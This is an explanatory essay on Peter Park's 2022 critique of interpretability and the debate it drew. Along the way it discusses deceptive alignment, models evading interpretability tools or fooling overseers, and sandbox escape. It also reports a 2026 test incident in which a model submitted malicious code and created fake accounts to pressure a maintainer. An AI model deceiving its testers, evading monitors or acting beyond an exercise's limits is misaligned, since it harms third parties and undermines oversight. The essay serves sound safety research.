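# "The limited upside of interpretability": Peter S. Park's 2022 argument and the debate over it

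## What Park argued, and against what hopes

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internals. It is needed because engineers don't write a large network line by line. An automatic training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which may number in the billions, until the outputs are good. This gives the engineers a working system but no description of how it works. Each time the network runs, the input produces more numbers inside it, called activations. Researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, but for decades few expected to find out what the numbers meant. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that the models were conventionally seen as inscrutable "black boxes", and credits the researcher Chris Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to understand them.

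Olah's work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into features (the concepts it represents) and circuits (the connections that compute with them). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. By 2022 researchers had fragments of such a specification. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, that recognise written text. Others had found "induction heads", components of language models that continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in a text, they predict B when A appears again.

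One interpretability tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to detect one property. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which came into wide use only after 2022 and splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. The main alternative to interpretability is behavioural testing, which means learning about a model by running it and watching what it does.

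### Why researchers wanted to look inside

Behavioural testing can miss a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons. Safety researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a model that behaves well in training or testing while pursuing other goals that it would act on later. Such a model passes the tests, and does so more easily if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is, or may be, in a test.

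In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Evan Hubinger (2022) gave two reasons for looking inside models. First, a deceptively aligned model might defect only in situations that testers find very hard to simulate, so good behaviour in the situations they can simulate is weak evidence that it is aligned. Second, unless people can watch how training changes a model's internal structure, they have to get that structure right on the first try. Hubinger was very sceptical of humanity's ability to get almost anything right on the first try.

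A few months earlier, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2022) had collected 19 arguments for the field in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, ranging from better regulation to forecasting sudden jumps in capability. In an off-the-cuff vote, a small discussion group ranked the detection of deception second. Nanda was optimistic about it because training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how its thoughts look from inside, so a deceptive model whose outputs give nothing away might still be easy to catch from its activations. Nanda compared the model to a person having their mind read by sophisticated aliens. The person would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that the aliens' instruments would miss. Others in the group were less sure, because a model that expected a scan might learn to deceive out of habit, without having any recognisably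 deceptive thoughts at the time.

A related hope was eliciting latent knowledge, which meant getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when its normal output would not. Hubinger thought a tool that could reliably establish whether a model internally represents a given fact might solve the problem, at least for models that were not trying to evade the tool. Another hope concerned the culture of the field. In Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah compares AI developers to builders who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood. Once they have watched someone analyse a bridge's structure properly, they start to find the lack of such analysis elsewhere alarming.

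None of these people thought the work would be easy. Hubinger's "tech tree" has eight levels and depends on a distinction between two kinds of question. Researchers can answer "What does this component do?" one piece at a time, starting with the easy pieces, but detecting deception means answering a question about the whole model: "Does anything, anywhere in this model, do X?" Hubinger called this extremely difficult when the model is trying to evade detection, since a strategy as simple as rarely thinking about deception might be enough. Hubinger thought it more promising to check early on for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and to make sure that the model never acquired it.

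When Park's critique appeared in November 2022, supporters of interpretability already agreed that the field had much left to do. Park argued that they had misjudged the kind of difficulty they faced.

### The argument

Park came to interpretability from outside computer science. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Dr. Peter S. Park* describes a mathematician and cognitive scientist who applies evolutionary theory and the social sciences to the dynamics between people and AI; the Harvard doctorate followed in 2023. Park is also an alumnus of the lab of Joseph Henrich, a scholar of cultural evolution, according to Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (2)*. *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning* (Park, 2022), which is typical of this earlier work, models the pressures on learning among human ancestors to try to explain why people misjudge evidence, without examining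 neurons. The critique of interpretability takes the same approach throughout, explaining behaviour from a few principles about selection rather than from the underlying mechanisms.

Peter S. Park published his critique, *The limited upside of interpretability*, in 2022 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers discuss their plans. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Park expected companies to reach AGI through deep learning, the training of large neural networks, with at most a small extra step.

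The central idea is computational irreducibility, a term coined by the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. The argument also depends on the difference between fine-grained and coarse-grained descriptions. A fine-grained description covers a system's small parts, such as the circuits of a network or the molecules of a gas. A coarse-grained description uses a few summary properties, such as temperature and pressure, and discards the rest.

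1. Biology is the best reference class for large neural networks.
2. Ecosystems are often computationally irreducible, because nobody can specify the relevant features of a niche in advance, because ecological communities are complex, and because living things bring about novel states.
3. The same reasons probably apply to an advanced AI system interacting with its environment.
4. The most efficient way to predict what such a system will do is therefore to run it in that exact environment.
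5. The only predictions likely to hold out-of-distribution, in conditions unlike those of a system's training or testing, come from coarse-grained models built on sound first principles, and those models predict little.

Park takes his comparison with biology from Olah, whose research programme he is attacking. Olah had written that machine learning has "the elegance of biology, not the elegance of math or physics", because a simple training rule produces intricate structure much as evolution does. Olah found the likeness encouraging, but Park reads it as a warning because biologists have a poor record of predicting the systems they study.

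Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011) explain that record in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*. An astronomer can calculate where the earth will be relative to the sun millions of years from now without calculating everything the solar system does in between. In an irreducible system, a forecaster has no such shortcut and has to work through every step. This can be true even when the system follows simple deterministic rules and the forecaster knows its starting state exactly. Irreducibility therefore differs from chaos, in which small errors in measuring the starting state grow until the forecast is worthless.

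Their illustration is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. Each cell is white, grey or black, and its next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from one grey cell, the pattern keeps changing for thousands of steps and appears to settle only near the end of a 9,000-step run. They write that it is not clear anyone could have predicted the final state without running the rule. They also show three runs whose starting rows differ in a single cell and which end up looking nothing alike. Park later used these three runs to make the point to a commenter, but the long run comes closer to illustrating it. The three runs show how much a small change at the start can matter, which is also a property of chaotic systems.

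Beckage and colleagues give their reasons for thinking that ecosystems are like this. Anyone who models a species' response to a new climate must choose which features of its surroundings to include, and once conditions leave the observed range, they have little basis for choosing. The number of possible interactions also rises steeply with each added species, and interactions change in strength, or even reverse, as the mix of species changes. Finally, organisms create opportunities that did not exist before. When trees evolved, they made room for climbing animals and for plants that live on branches. Beckage and colleagues compare this to the economy, where a forecaster a century ago could hardly have priced an internet search company, because neither computers nor the web existed.

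Park extends the argument from ecosystems to AI in one sentence, writing that the three factors "also seem likely to apply" to AI agents in their training or deployment environments. The details are easy to fill in. Developers cannot list in advance which features of the world will affect a system's behaviour once people use it. The system has a vast number of interacting parts, and it also interacts with users and other software. If it is capable enough, it will also change its surroundings and then face situations that its own actions created.

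In the discussion under the post, Park gave the example of a model that would behave differently in a world where someone had broken RSA encryption, which protects much of the internet's traffic. Testers with human-level abilities cannot build that world, so they cannot test the model in it. Park argued that full access to the model's internals would not be enough, because half of the interaction lies outside the model. This is the best version of the case for running a system in its real environment or an exact copy of it, because it holds even if interpretability researchers understand the network perfectly. But the example is also a problem for Park's preferred alternative, because testers cannot run a system in an environment they cannot build.

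That leaves coarse-grained models. Nobody can follow each molecule of a gas, but the gas law relates temperature and pressure well enough because the differences between molecules average out. Similarly, ecologists may be unable to predict which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest canopy but still roughly predict the overall mix of species. They doubt that averaging works as well in ecosystems as in gases, though, because local interactions matter more. Coarse-grained models usually predict the direction of a change but not its size. Park borrows an example from a textbook on social evolution, in which a model of voting might predict higher turnout in a national crisis but could not predict how much higher.

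Park allows one exception, the biologist Ronald Fisher's principle that most sexually reproducing species produce half males and half females. Suppose a generation of M males and F females has N offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has N/M offspring and the average female N/F. If males are scarce, N/M is larger, and parents who tend to have sons will have more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until M equals F, and the same logic works in reverse when females are scarce. (The argument assumes that sons and daughters take equal parental resources to raise.) It gives an exact ratio for an enormous range of species, without any information about which genes are involved or how they act. Park comments that such successes are extremely rare, and that even this one concerns a single trait among countless others.

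Another of Park's biological examples is closer to the worry about deceptive alignment. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, but it gave animals a drive for sex, and with contraception, sex need not produce descendants. The genome therefore carries a proxy goal that diverges from the original one in a new environment, which is what people fear from AI. Scientists learned this almost entirely by observing behaviour and reasoning about selection, and they still understand very little about which genes produce the drive. Park expected deceptive intent in a network to be at least as hard to read from internal data.

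### How firm the ecology is

Park's argument depends heavily on Beckage and colleagues, who argue but do not prove that many ecosystems are computationally irreducible. Their paper contains no theorem about ecosystems and no demonstration for any particular one, and they use "we argue", "we suggest" and "likely" in its key sentences. They reserve "conjecture" for a narrower idea, that predictive skill falls as a system grows more complex and then stops falling past some threshold. In the summary, they list "establishing computational irreducibility" among the remaining challenges.

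They distinguish how predictable a system is in principle, given the best possible model, from how well scientists can predict it with the models they have. Ecologists have failed, for example, to predict which imported species will become invasive, but an irreducible problem or bad models could explain this failure equally well. The authors acknowledge that telling the two apart is a challenge, and they deny that modelling is useless in irreducible systems. In a follow-up, Beckage (2012) says only that a forest's detailed state is "very difficult" to predict without letting the forest run its course. Ecologists also disagree about how well such systems can be predicted. Pennekamp and colleagues (2017) cite both pessimists and researchers who show mechanistic models making precise and reliable predictions.

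Park drops some of this caution in his post. He writes that ecosystems "often have" irreducible dynamics, and that an analogous argument "correctly deduces" the same for brains and genomes interacting with their environments, although nobody had deduced it even for ecosystems.

### Three conclusions and a warning

Park draws three conclusions for AI safety. The first is that fine-grained interpretability of an AGI-scale model, such as interpreting its circuits, may be intractable if researchers have only a short time. The second is that eliciting latent knowledge from fine-grained internal data may be intractable under the same condition, which Park supports only by referring back to the first conclusion. The third is that coarse-grained models, such as game theory, have a realistic chance of making robust, though limited, predictions. Park therefore argues that safety plans should be simple.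 His example is to limit the actions available to an AI system, guided by game theory and mechanism design (the study of how to design rules that lead self-interested agents to a desired result).

Park knew that companies would find such plans unattractive, since a tightly restricted system is less useful. He warned them against motivated reasoning, because wanting an AGI that is both safe and profitable is no evidence that studying its internals will produce one.

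Park gave a more pointed warning to Anthropic, which he said planned to rely on interpreting large models at the level of circuits, and which had raised $580 million. He cited the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain, as a cautionary tale for how to spend the money. The lead investor in that funding round was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business had just collapsed amid signs of fraud. Both he and Anthropic had close ties to the effective altruism movement, and Park feared that the movement might never recover its credibility if the public blamed Anthropic for an AI disaster too.

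Park concedes that a fine-grained causal understanding of a large model "may be theoretically achievable given enough time and computational resources". Park's hopeful precedent is gene editing, where scientists have learned through immense trial and error to predict some effects of an edit using only the genetic code. Park also grants that researchers can access the inside of a neural network far more easily than the inside of a brain, but guesses that this will speed up the work only moderately.

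Park hedges mostly at the start and end of the post, where he says that AGI systems will "plausibly" be irreducible and that interpreting them "may be intractable". He is much more confident in between, where he says that there is "no shortcut" to predicting an irreducible agent, that coarse-grained models can make only narrow predictions, and that the Human Brain Project failed because of irreducibility. He gives no probability for any step, so readers cannot tell how much his doubts should weaken the conclusions.

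The concession is also hard to reconcile with the confident middle of the argument. If a system has no shortcut, more years of research will not find one. If more years might produce understanding good enough for prediction, then the system was reducible in the respects that matter, and the obstacle is just that research is slow. When commenters pressed the point, Park chose the second reading, apologised for the miscommunication, and said that useful results from mechanistic interpretability would come at a rate that was "slow, not zero". That view is reasonable, but irreducibility does little to support it, because the concept concerns how many steps of computation it takes to find out what a system will do, not how many years researchers need to learn something useful about it.

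## Does irreducibility rule out useful prediction?

Park's argument works only if irreducibility blocks the kind of prediction that safety researchers want, and if the slow progress of brain research is a fair guide to progress with neural networks. Commenters under *The limited upside of interpretability* disputed both points, and Park answered most of them.

### Coarse questions about a fine-grained system

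A commenter named Erik agreed that nobody will predict an AGI's exact actions without running it, but doubted that this matters much, since impossibility results sometimes make no difference in practice. Erik argued that researchers could use detailed knowledge of a model to answer broad questions about it. For example, nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Erik then imagined a chess program consisting of one large neural network. If researchers found from its internals that it searched ahead through possible moves and put a high value on winning positions, they could guess that it was a good player before it had played a game.

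Chess is a favourable case for prediction because the rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. People's confidence in AlphaZero also comes largely from behavioural testing, since it is based on the system's results. But the example still shows that an outcome can be predictable when its details are not, which is all Erik needed to show.

Park conceded that he was "not completely pessimistic" about coarse-grained information, but thought a researcher would have to be extremely lucky to extract the important facts quickly. This answer no longer depends on irreducibility, because if a lucky researcher could extract those facts quickly, a shortcut exists. The disagreement is then about how hard the shortcut is to find.

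Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, suggested that if an AI system had separate parts for modelling the world, making plans and valuing outcomes, researchers could study the plans and values and ignore details such as how the system represents chairs. Park agreed that such a design would help, but guessed that a system simple enough to be predictable would be too simple to reach AGI. Beren also hoped for a theory of neural networks resembling statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk properties of a gas from the behaviour of its molecules. Park would have welcomed one, but expected local interactions to matter too much for the details to average out fully. Beckage and colleagues had raised the same doubt about most ecosystems.

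Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument "proves much too much". Park's post treats brains interacting with their environments as irreducible, yet people constantly make useful predictions about one another from goals, habits and knowledge. Knowing goals is especially useful here, since checking whether an AI is aligned largely means finding out what it is trying to do. Park replied, "I completely agree with everything you said", but said his main point had been that it is difficult to identify a person's intentions just from access to their brain. Beth had mentioned that difficulty too, but only to say that it wasn't the argument in the post.

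This exchange weakened the original argument more than Park's friendly tone suggests. If a brain is irreducible and a short list of goals still predicts much of what its owner will do, then irreducibility does not prevent useful prediction. Park can still argue that researchers will have to learn a system's goals from its behaviour because they won't be able to read them from its internals, but he needs other evidence for that.

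His reason was that any model of intent built from internal data relies on assumptions that researchers cannot guarantee in an unfamiliar environment. Another commenter pointed out that Park was using two standards, since he required simple behavioural models only to rest on principles "likely to be valid" in the new environment, but faulted models built from internals because nobody could guarantee their assumptions. No science apart from fundamental physics offers such guarantees, the commenter wrote. Coarse-grained models work well in new conditions in chemistry but badly in ecology. Neural networks are very complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are easy to reproduce, as in chemistry. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which resemblance would matter more, and thought that "computational irreducibility" obscured the question by treating a matter of degree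 as a yes-or-no property. Park did not answer this comment, which is the most damaging one in the discussion.

### A test on cellular automata

In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld reported in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that they had tried to coarse-grain all 256 "elementary" cellular automata, the kind of system Wolfram used to illustrate irreducibility. Each cell is either 0 or 1, so a cell and its two neighbours can take eight combinations of values. A rule sets the cell's next value for each combination, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

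To coarse-grain a rule, they divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a new rule that the symbols would follow. Write f for the original rule, g for the new one, P for the replacement of blocks by symbols, and a for the starting row. They required that

P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a))

for every possible starting row. In other words, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising has to give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. Some rules with complicated behaviour turned out to have very simple summaries.

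Rule 146 is one of these, and its summary can be checked by hand. It produces a pattern that looks random. A cell becomes 1 only if the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour are currently 111, 100 or 001. If three adjacent cells are all 1 after a step, and a, b, c, d and e are the five cells that determined their values, then abc, bcd and cde must each have been one of those triples.

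- If abc is 111, then bcd begins with 11 and must also be 111, and the same goes for cde. All five cells are 1.
- If abc is 100, then bcd begins with 00 and must be 001. But then cde begins with 01, and no permitted triple does.
- If abc is 001, then bcd begins with 01, which fails immediately.

So three adjacent 1s can only come from five adjacent 1s. Likewise, five can only come from seven, and seven from nine. Now divide the row into blocks of three, and call a block black if it reads 111 and white otherwise. Three steps from now, a block can be black only if all nine cells in that block and its two neighbours are 1 now. If they are, the block will be black, because 111 always produces a 1. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours are black now. This is rule 128, under which black regions shrink from their edges.

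The summary lets a forecaster skip the step-by-step computation. If the longest run of 1s in the starting row is 1,001 cells, no three adjacent 1s will remain after 500 steps. The forecaster still can't say whether any particular cell will be 1. Extreme sensitivity to the starting row doesn't prevent this kind of forecast either. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one white block in the starting row of rule 146 with a different white block. The change spread through the fine pattern without limit, while the pattern of black and white blocks stayed the same. Park had used this kind of sensitivity, in another automaton, to argue that interpretability tools would fail to predict behaviour in new environments.

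### What the automata leave open

Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, and it may be easier to predict than it looks. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Hudcová and Mikolov, 2021) cites earlier work that maps it onto rule 90, a linear rule that mathematicians can analyse with algebra.

Rule 110 is a harder test, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. It was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible, and they call its one predictable summary "trivial". The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it. If an observer labels that sequence 1 and every other block of five cells 0, every label is 0 from the first step onward. A safety researcher would like a guarantee that some pattern will never appear, but this particular pattern is of no interest.

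In their later paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a somewhat better example, an automaton with 14 cell states that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Its coarse summary tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them. However, the automaton's inventors had left parts of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld obtained the summary after filling those gaps with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged. The example proves that an irreducible system can have a predictable summary with some content, but it doesn't show how common such systems are.

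Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse summary for sixteen elementary rules, namely rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants under swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They suspected that they had simply run out of computing power. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, found some support for this: the share of rules with a coarse summary rises strongly as the blocks get larger. Hudcová and Mikolov report a 2015 study that reduced the list to rules 30 and 45 and their negations. But Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells, made no progress on the sixteen, and described the question as open. The results may differ because Song and Grochow only looked for summaries that were themselves elementary rules.

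A bigger problem in applying these results to AI is that safety researchers have to start with a particular question, such as whether a model is deceptive. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried large numbers of possible summaries and kept whatever worked. They concluded that the system determines which summaries are valid and the observer can only choose among those. The work on automata doesn't show that a neural network has a valid summary that answers the safety researchers' question.

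Israeli and Goldenfeld also attributed their success to the simplicity of the underlying rules. With blocks of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules. With random four-state automata, whose rule tables are the same size as those of the two-cell blocks, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. A large neural network comes from a simple training procedure, but it has billions of weights, which carry a great deal of detail from the training data. It is not obvious whether such a network is more like the elementary rules or the random automata.

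### Degrees of prediction

In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher of science Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argued more generally that unpredictability does not follow from irreducibility. Wolfram wrote that forecasting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation" as the system itself goes through, but he did not define the phrase precisely. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore considered several definitions and asked what each would rule out.

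One definition of irreducibility relies on the halting theorem, which states that no single algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The theorem rules out a universal method of prediction, but different algorithms can still settle large families of cases, so it does not rule out ordinary scientific forecasting.

Under another definition, a process is irreducible if no algorithm can compute its outcome with work that grows more slowly than that of the process itself. Different algorithms for the same problem can have different rates of growth. If a colony of bacteria starts with one cell and doubles every generation, counting each division separately takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n. Doubling the total each time takes about n steps, and calculating 2ⁿ directly takes only about log n. But rates of growth only determine which algorithm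 is faster when n is very large. Over any finite period, two algorithms with the same rate of growth can run at different speeds, and the faster one can predict the slower.

Some philosophers have instead defined irreducible processes as those whose outcomes are NP-hard to predict, which roughly means that every known method of finding the exact answer becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that computer scientists routinely find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems in a reasonable time.

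On every definition, then, irreducibility rules out only prediction that covers all cases, extends over unlimited time or is perfectly precise. No science meets these standards. Forecasters measure success on a continuous scale, such as the Brier score used in meteorology, on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two forecasters who are each right on six rainy days out of ten. The one who claims 60% confidence scores 0.48, and the one who claims 90% scores 0.66. Both forecasts are imperfect but score much better than the worst possible.

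Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far in adding that irreducibility disappears under coarse-graining however one defines it. The evidence comes from Israeli and Goldenfeld, who could not coarse-grain sixteen rules and whose coarse-grained version of rule 110 was trivial, so it doesn't support such a general claim. Tabatabaei Ghomi's main argument doesn't depend on that claim, and it gives a technical basis to the unnamed commenter's complaint about yes-or-no properties. Park's statement that there is "no shortcut" is at best true of exact prediction, which nobody in the discussion hoped for.

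### The AI and the world together

Remmelt, another commenter, defended Park by arguing that Erik had tested the argument against a kind of misalignment that researchers can already imagine and might find inside the model, whereas Park had written about the whole system formed by an AI and its environment. An AI might cause a catastrophe through feedback between its actions and the rest of the world, without ever representing an intention to deceive or kill. Predicting that, Remmelt argued, would require simulating the larger system, which no computer could do.

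The automata can't be used to answer this, because they have no outside world. But Remmelt was asking whether interpretability could detect most or all lethal outcomes over the long term, while Erik had only argued that it might detect some important ones. Remmelt's standard would also rule out every other method, including running the model in a laboratory. Part of the defence also relies on chaos, which Beckage and colleagues distinguish from irreducibility.

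### The brain as a precedent

Park also supports his argument with the record of neuroscience, particularly the Human Brain Project. In *The limited upside of interpretability*, he blames the project's failure on irreducibility, which he says "imposed a hard limit" on what it could achieve. As evidence that the failure was predictable, Park cites a boycott by almost a thousand neuroscientists a year after the project began, and quotes a report from the *Guardian*. According to that report, the project's head, Henry Markram, had sidelined the scientists who studied thought and behaviour, leaving a simulation that would be built up from individual neurons. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the goal of a larger simulation "radically premature".

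These are complaints about management and timing. A later attempt might succeed where a premature one failed, so Dayan's criticism fits badly with a permanent limit. It is much more consistent with Park's milder claim that this kind of work takes longer than its backers expect.

Several commenters preferred ordinary explanations for the project's failure. Esben agreed that it had failed but thought the cause looked like poor project management and strategy, and so held few lessons for other projects. Beren, who admitted having no experience of the project, suspected mismanagement, overoptimistic goals and hype, and said that neuroscience as a whole had kept advancing at a reasonable pace. Erik thought the project might have been more ambitious than interpretability research, since its goal seemed to be very fine-grained prediction. None of them gave an inside account of what went wrong, so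 their explanations are no better documented than Park's. But Park's argument depends on the cause, since a failure due to bad management would not be evidence about irreducibility.

Beren also gave six reasons why neural networks should be easier to study than brains. Researchers know a network's complete wiring and how each unit works, the exact procedure by which it learned, and all the data it learned from. They can experiment on identical copies, read every weight and activation instantly and without error, and change any of them as precisely as they like. An interpretability researcher can therefore load a model, alter one part, look at a huge number of outputs and try again. By contrast, a neuroscientist may spend months training mice, then insert instruments that make noisy recordings of a tiny fraction of the brain's activity, and still be unsure what the intervention changed.

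Park had already anticipated the general point about access in the post, answering that it did not address the "core issue" of irreducibility. That reply is much weaker once irreducibility no longer rules out coarse-grained prediction. A better reply is that access to data is different from understanding. Researchers could read every number in a neural network long before they could explain any of them, so Beren's list shows that experiments will be fast and cheap, but not how many will be needed. The Human Brain Project can't settle this, because its scientists never had comparable access to a brain. Neuroscience is a useful precedent for Park if it would still be slow with perfect measurements, but it is weak evidence about AI if it is slow mainly because brains are hard to measure.

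Even then, the precedent might not apply to interpretability research. Park told Erik that neuroscientists had achieved some success with coarse-grained information about the brain and very little with fine-grained information. Esben pointed out that mechanistic interpretability mostly works with features and circuits, a level above individual neurons, much as neuroscientists study pathways through the brain. By Park's own account of neuroscience, that level is more promising. Park replied that deceptive intent would probably be fine-grained when viewed from the inside, but he was guessing from how hard it is to trace behaviour to genes.

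Park also reminded Esben that researchers who knew everything about a network and its training would still not know everything about the environment in which people would use it. A neuroscientist with a perfect scan of someone's brain would face the same problem. So would anyone who predicts a person's behaviour from their goals, but Park had already agreed with Beth that such predictions are often very useful.

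## Is it better to look inside a model or to run it?

Even if useful shortcuts exist, researchers might learn more, and sooner, by running a model than by studying its internals. In the discussion under *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park told Erik that the safety plans most likely to help are those that make behavioural testing less dangerous. He had in mind something like the maximum-containment laboratories where virologists handle the deadliest pathogens. For AI, this would include air-gapping, which cuts a computer off from outside networks, and sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment.

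Erik agreed that safe experiments would be useful but didn't think they could replace interpretability. To expose a deceptively aligned model, testers must either give it a real opportunity to do harm or fool it into thinking it has one, and Erik saw big obstacles to fooling it. Erik conceded that any detailed story about solving deception, including the one about interpretability, was unrealistically optimistic, but found the interpretability story more plausible than most.

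Beren objected that running a dangerous model is itself dangerous, so researchers should learn as much as they can beforehand. They could rule out some obviously dangerous systems early by examining the weights directly or running single components in isolation. Beren also wanted a secure test environment where interpretability tools constantly scanned the running model for deception or signs that it had detected that it was in a simulation. Beren thought air-gapping alone was a bad idea against a superintelligence. Park agreed with having several lines of defence, provided that each did more good than harm.

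Beren's plan also includes the secure laboratory, so by this point the two positions were close. But Park's plan has a problem, because he held that the best way to predict a system is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it. Most useful environments are connected to the rest of the world, so the more securely testers isolate a model, the less the test resembles its later use.

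The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, ran into this problem in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm, but has since tightened its security on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

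That principle is Park's, and the incident is a good argument for it. The incident also supports Beren's warning about learning about a model by running it. It favours testing as the method that reveals more, because the misbehaviour showed up in the model's actions. But Mythos 5 acted in the open, and Erik was worried about a model that would hide its misbehaviour.

### Predictions in unfamiliar conditions

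Park told Esben that the main benefit of interpretability, if it worked, would be to predict harmful behaviour early enough to prevent it, for example by retraining a model after detecting deceptive intent. But he thought that any model of deceptive intent researchers built from an AI's internals would be guaranteed to hold only in the environments where they had tested it, because they cannot fully know the deployment environment.

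Park's example of the sex drive, which biologists understood from behaviour rather than from genes, supports behavioural testing less than he suggests. The clearest evidence that the drive had diverged from reproduction came from the new environment itself, once people had contraception. With a deceptively aligned AI, the equivalent evidence would appear only after the model had begun to act on its other goals. Park admitted in the same reply that testing without a theory also makes poor predictions out of distribution. His objection therefore applies to both methods, and the choice between them depends on how badly each does when conditions change.

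Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, measured this for a modest kind of prediction, namely whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, had answered a question correctly. They used five tasks, each in a familiar form and two altered forms. The alterations, such as typos, a different language or an unfamiliar currency format, kept the task the same but made the model less accurate.

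The researchers compared three sources of evidence. The first was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own output. The second was probes on activations chosen without knowing what those activations did. The third was activations that earlier experiments had shown to carry a step in the model's reasoning.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, belongs to the last group. In one task the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" and has to supply "Anna". The model first works out whether the answer is the first name or the second, and researchers can locate the activations that represent this position. To predict whether the model will get a new sentence right, they copy those activations from the new sentence into the model while it processes several familiar sentences that it normally gets right. If the copied activations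 make it choose the same position in those sentences as it chose in the new one, it has probably solved the new sentence in its usual way, and the method predicts a correct answer. Otherwise, the method predicts a mistake.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives results for two of the altered tasks. In the price task, the model must judge whether an item's cost lies between two bounds.

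| Task and alteration | Method | Familiar form | Altered form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, changed to another language | Model's confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Names, changed to another language | Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Prices, in a different currency format | Probe on the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Prices, in a different currency format | Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

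Counterfactual simulation came first in 8 of the 10 altered settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On the price task, the ordinary probe was the better predictor under familiar conditions but did little better than guessing after the currency format changed. Park was right to distrust a probe that has been shown to work only under the conditions it was trained on. But he saw little reason to expect any prediction from a model's internals to carry over to new conditions, and here one did when the researchers knew which activations the model was using.

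But the method depends on that knowledge. One of the five tasks was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from abstract algebra to international law. The questions have little in common except their format, so Huang and colleagues had a very incomplete account of how the model answers them. Even on the familiar form, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for the model's confidence. Deception by a large model would probably be more like the exam than the name task, because it could take many forms and nobody has a full account of the mechanism. Llama also had no incentive to hide its mistakes, and a change of currency format is much milder than the new environments Park had in mind.

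Counterfactual simulation runs the model several extra times for every prediction, so it takes more computation than just getting the answer and isn't a shortcut in Wolfram's sense. The extra runs provide a judgement about whether to trust the answer, which the output alone doesn't. This is closer to Beren's picture of interpretability tools used within a test than to a choice between looking inside a model and running it.

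### Could interpretability help the wrong side?

Park's second objection was that interpretability might do harm. He argued that any channel that carries information about a model to its overseers could also help a misaligned AI escape its sandbox, so researchers should open one only if it helps them more than it helps the AI. He guessed that behavioural testing would usually meet this standard, because it yields information efficiently and people understand how to limit the risks. He thought interpretability was more likely to fall short, because it yields information slowly and its tools are complicated.

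Slow progress would make interpretability less valuable, but to show that it was dangerous, Park needed to explain how an AI would exploit it. His main suggestion was that an AI that knew about the interpretability tools could give researchers a false sense of security. Beren replied that this seemed much harder than influencing people in the normal way, by acting in the world while running. The AI probably wouldn't know which tools its overseers were using, and they could apply some of them before running it.

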